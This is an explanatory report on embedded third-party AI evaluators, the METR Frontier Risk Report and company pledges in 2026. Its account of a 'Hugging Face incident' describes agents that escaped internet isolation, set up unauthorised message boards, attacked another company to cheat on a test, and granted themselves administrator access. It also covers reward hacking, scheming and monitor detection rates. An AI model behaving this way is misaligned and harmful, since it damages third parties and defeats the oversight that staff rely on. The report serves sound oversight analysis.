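- **How uncertain is the result?** Look for intervals, alternative estimates and words such as "preliminary" in the longer text.
- **How long did the longest single run last?** If only the access period appears, the test is not evidence about agents that work for days.
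- **What changed afterwards?** Look for a specific fix that the developer connects to the finding, and for a second test that shows it worked.

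## Evaluators inside the companies: what longer access adds

Most outside tests have examined a model shortly before its public release, often at the final checkpoint. Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because during months of internal use a misaligned model could already have started unauthorised agents inside the company or sabotaged the training of its successor. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing the model alone cannot check either.

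Companies have already had trouble with models they use internally. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) recounts that a Mythos model gained unauthorised access during an internal deployment at Anthropic. The company found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began during a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Booth reports that the models were trying to cheat. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and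 the information they took helped them score higher.

An internal-only research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. The sequence below combines the disclosure dates in Booth's article with OpenAI's account, as reported by CyberScoop and by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*.

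| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents running on the internal model find a way to exchange messages through a shared software service and to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags the activity, but the run continues |
| 4–5 July | The service fails; OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
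| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board, and later attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account, and METR publishes an independent investigation |

While responding in early July, OpenAI staff accidentally cleared the agents' first message board, which they did not know existed. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but by the investigators' counts, which Muncaster reports, 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and over 700 joined the attack.

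OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It named four patterns: reward hacking (raising a score by exploiting the test), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. A short test of a single agent might reveal the reward hacking but would probably miss the other three.

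Side effects of the agents' runs also persisted after the runs ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, gave itself administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

### Whether a test before release could have caught it

Apollo claims that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident. For the internal model, this is true almost by definition, because OpenAI never intended to release it and so no pre-release test was due. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model a prototype and has since deactivated it. Even if outsiders had received the model, reproducing the incident would have required hundreds of agents sharing a service, perhaps for weeks.

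A model test would also have missed the failures in OpenAI's procedures. Staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, and they restarted the evaluations without knowing how the agents had been communicating. An OpenAI employee told Booth, on condition of anonymity, that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal Codex platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

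Apollo's claim is too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR found that the model's final checkpoint cheated frequently. This was a warning about reward hacking, but nothing in the test pointed to an attack on another company. OpenAI's statements about the model are also hard to reconcile. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in late July that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were meant for public release, but its August account included GPT-5.6 Sol among them. OpenAI may have meant an unreleased version.

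The claim also does not show that an evaluator working inside OpenAI would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider and did not stop it. An embedded evaluator might have asked why the run was continuing after the alert, or might have missed the alert's importance, as the staff did. Apollo was preparing to do this kind of work when it published the argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The incident is good evidence for testing models before heavy internal use and for checking a company's monitoring, and embedding evaluators is one way to do both.

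### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before the incident, METR had tried assessing companies as a whole in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving.

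The report concerns "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR organised its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests, information from the companies, public documents and a red-team exercise inside Anthropic.

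METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust, so a company that looked for one and tried to shut it down would probably have succeeded. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The events at OpenAI partly support that forecast. The agents coordinated without permission and replaced their message board within days of losing it, though this was not a full rogue deployment, because OpenAI's staff had started them. As far as OpenAI could tell, the agents were trying to complete the test, so the incident is better evidence of means and opportunity than of any motive to escape human control.

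METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report which company had the weakest safeguards.

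The participating companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a one-month assessment goes out of date quickly. METR published the report in May, the same month OpenAI's agents first found a way to communicate, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others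 followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Incident reporting matters because the law requires little of it. Booth notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

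Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as including a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge is easier to keep than Altman's, because a company could work with an outside evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

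Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive access. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

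OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpreting models' internal calculations). The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Team and duration | What it can publish |
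|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Six people; continuing access pledged | Its conclusions, with redactions that Anthropic can require but no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing or internal use | Six people; four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
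| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later assessment of monitoring planned | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Its own report, after redactions, with no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training | – | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

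These projects differ in kind as well as length. Goodfire's looks more like technical help than oversight, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and design experiments to draw out misbehaviour.

OpenAI's restrictions on publishing could keep important findings from the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. Under those terms, Transluce could not have published results from any tests of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning, but outsiders would not know whether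 it had received one.

Apollo faces a different restriction. It can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from inaccurate gossip, but it also excludes some useful evidence, since employees may know about problems that nobody wrote down.

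### What longer access adds

OpenAI's agents found their first channel in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, at least five weeks later. A test window of ten business days, like METR's with Claude Opus 5.5, would have covered only a small part of that time. An evaluator who stayed throughout and was given the logs could have compared the agents' early messages with their later behaviour.

Records of internal use also provide far more agent-hours than a predeployment test. Bounding the failure rate of two-week runs at 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. A company with 38 agents working continuously would record 304 two-week stretches in 16 weeks, about the length of Apollo's pilot. The evaluator would not have to pay for the computing or wait for a separate experiment. The stretches are not fully independent, since an agent may carry a mistake in its notes from one to the next, so the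 bound would be somewhat higher. But the records would include the accumulated notes and leftover files that are missing from tests run in a fresh environment.

Such a record is only as good as the monitoring behind it. If monitors and reviewers catch a share s of failures, n runs without a detected failure give an approximate upper bound of:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 300 runs and perfect detection, the bound is 1%. It rises to 2% if reviewers would notice only half of the failures, and to 10% if they would notice one in ten. The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any failure. A model that deliberately hides its worst behaviour would break that assumption. This makes METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring especially useful, because it could give other evaluators an estimate of s.

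Logs also take a long time to read. At one message a minute, a team of six would need about five weeks of full-time work to read the agents' 70,000 messages. Evaluators will have to read samples or use other models to search the records, and either method can miss a rare event. Incident logs help evaluators decide where to look and let them count near misses themselves instead of relying on a company's selection. The employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI "for a while", which the public could not have learned from a system card.

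Embedded evaluators may also get to examine earlier checkpoints. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model could escape detection at the end of training if it chose carefully when to scheme and its reasoning had become hard to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might still reveal the scheming. Apollo is very uncertain about how likely this is, but its earlier work with OpenAI makes the idea more plausible. That work showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

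Apollo wants evaluators to review a record of what the developer changed during training and why, in addition to checkpoints, training data and rewards. The record matters because a company may add training data whenever it notices disturbing reasoning. Even if each correction is sensible, together they might teach the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour.

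For long-running agents, the rewards may be the most useful of these. OpenAI trained its internal model to be persistent. Before anyone left the model running for weeks, an evaluator with access to the training tasks could have checked whether it earned rewards for getting past obstacles it should have respected.

Evaluators can do these assessments while training continues, so they need not delay a release. Repeated visits would also let evaluators see whether a fix still works after a month of use.

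### What it still cannot show

Company employees are unusual users. They know the models well, work mainly on software and research, and can ask the people who trained a model why it is misbehaving. Members of the public will connect agents to their bank accounts, let them run unsupervised for longer and give them vaguer instructions, and some will try to misuse them. A year of good behaviour inside an AI company is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will behave when it manages bookings for a small hotel.

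Embedded evaluators could study how the public uses a model after release if the company shared its usage records. But customers' data needs protection, and the company may see only part of what an agent does on a customer's own computers. None of the pilots at OpenAI focuses on outside users, so they could miss failures that depend on an unfamiliar tool, a hostile website or another company's agents.

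Evidence about today's models also becomes less useful as developers build new ones. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will slightly more than double during Apollo's four months at OpenAI. Apollo's findings about training incentives may still apply to the next model if OpenAI trains it in a similar way. Its evidence about what models did in internal use will apply less well, since a more capable model may find options that the older ones never tried.

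### The evaluators' conditions and the companies' limits

Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and have no other significant business with the company or payment that depends on their findings.
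2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redactions are time-limited and restricted to interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding is safe even if they produce some.
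5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

OpenAI does fairly well on variety, with four organisations working on different questions. It falls well short on access, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic appears to come closer, at least for METR. Transluce can take its concerns to the OpenAI board's committee and describe its terms in public, which meets part of the third condition. Legal protection from retaliation is harder to find, and Transluce's published terms do not mention it. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter two months earlier in a personal capacity.

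Companies have serious reasons for withholding some information. Apollo distinguishes material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A company can protect the bulk material by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. Evaluators can remember a short secret despite those controls, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it.

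Apollo points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle secrets of this kind. It also suggests starting with older training runs, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. These are good ways to limit the commercial damage from a leak, although an old training run may reveal little about the newest methods.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that internal teams know their own systems best, so outside assessments should complement their work rather than replace it. That is a good reason to keep internal safety teams, and also a reason to let outside evaluators talk to them freely.

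### Criticisms of the new arrangements

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object that it does not provide what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

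OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting official confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but the pilot still does not give assessors the kind of access employees have.

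The missing Slack access could matter. Before the Hugging Face attack, one group at OpenAI might have known about the alert while another dealt with the failed service. An evaluator who could read both groups' conversations would have had a better chance of connecting the alert to the failure. The rule about unapproved employees is perhaps worse, because people with bad news may not want their employer to know they shared it.

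Gyges raises a different objection to the Anthropic arrangement, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Bank supervisors can rely on the law if a bank refuses to cooperate, but embedded evaluators depend on an agreement. OpenAI must approve any further access Transluce requests and each member of the embedded team. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected how it designed its Frontier Risk Report and which redactions it chose to challenge.

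Evaluators can now report how companies treat them. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A company that refuses a reasonable request would therefore suffer some damage to its reputation. But publishing a refusal cannot force the company to hand over evidence. METR's redacted study of AI research at Anthropic shows that even unusually deep access can leave the public without most of the important evidence.

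Gyges also doubts METR's independence and its capacity. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. Six people also seem too few to check a large company's safety commitments, investigate its incidents and examine its training.

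Evaluators and companies have taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing resources and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. OpenAI's rules cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These measures address financial ties better than friendships. In a field this small, companies would struggle to find experts without friends in the industry, so using several evaluators with different backgrounds is probably a better safeguard than banning social ties.

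Even with full access and complete independence, evaluators would still need to agree on what counts as adequate evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Apollo has made a start in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which sets out four claims that a developer should be able to defend:

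- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests did not reveal a tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The four claims are clearer than a general promise of safety, and one confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the third. But a log that shows no such attempts cannot prove that claim unless evaluators also know how many agent-hours it covers and how much misconduct the monitors miss. There is no agreed threshold for either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer could address both problems by stating, before the evaluators arrive, which results would make it pause training or withdraw a model from internal use.
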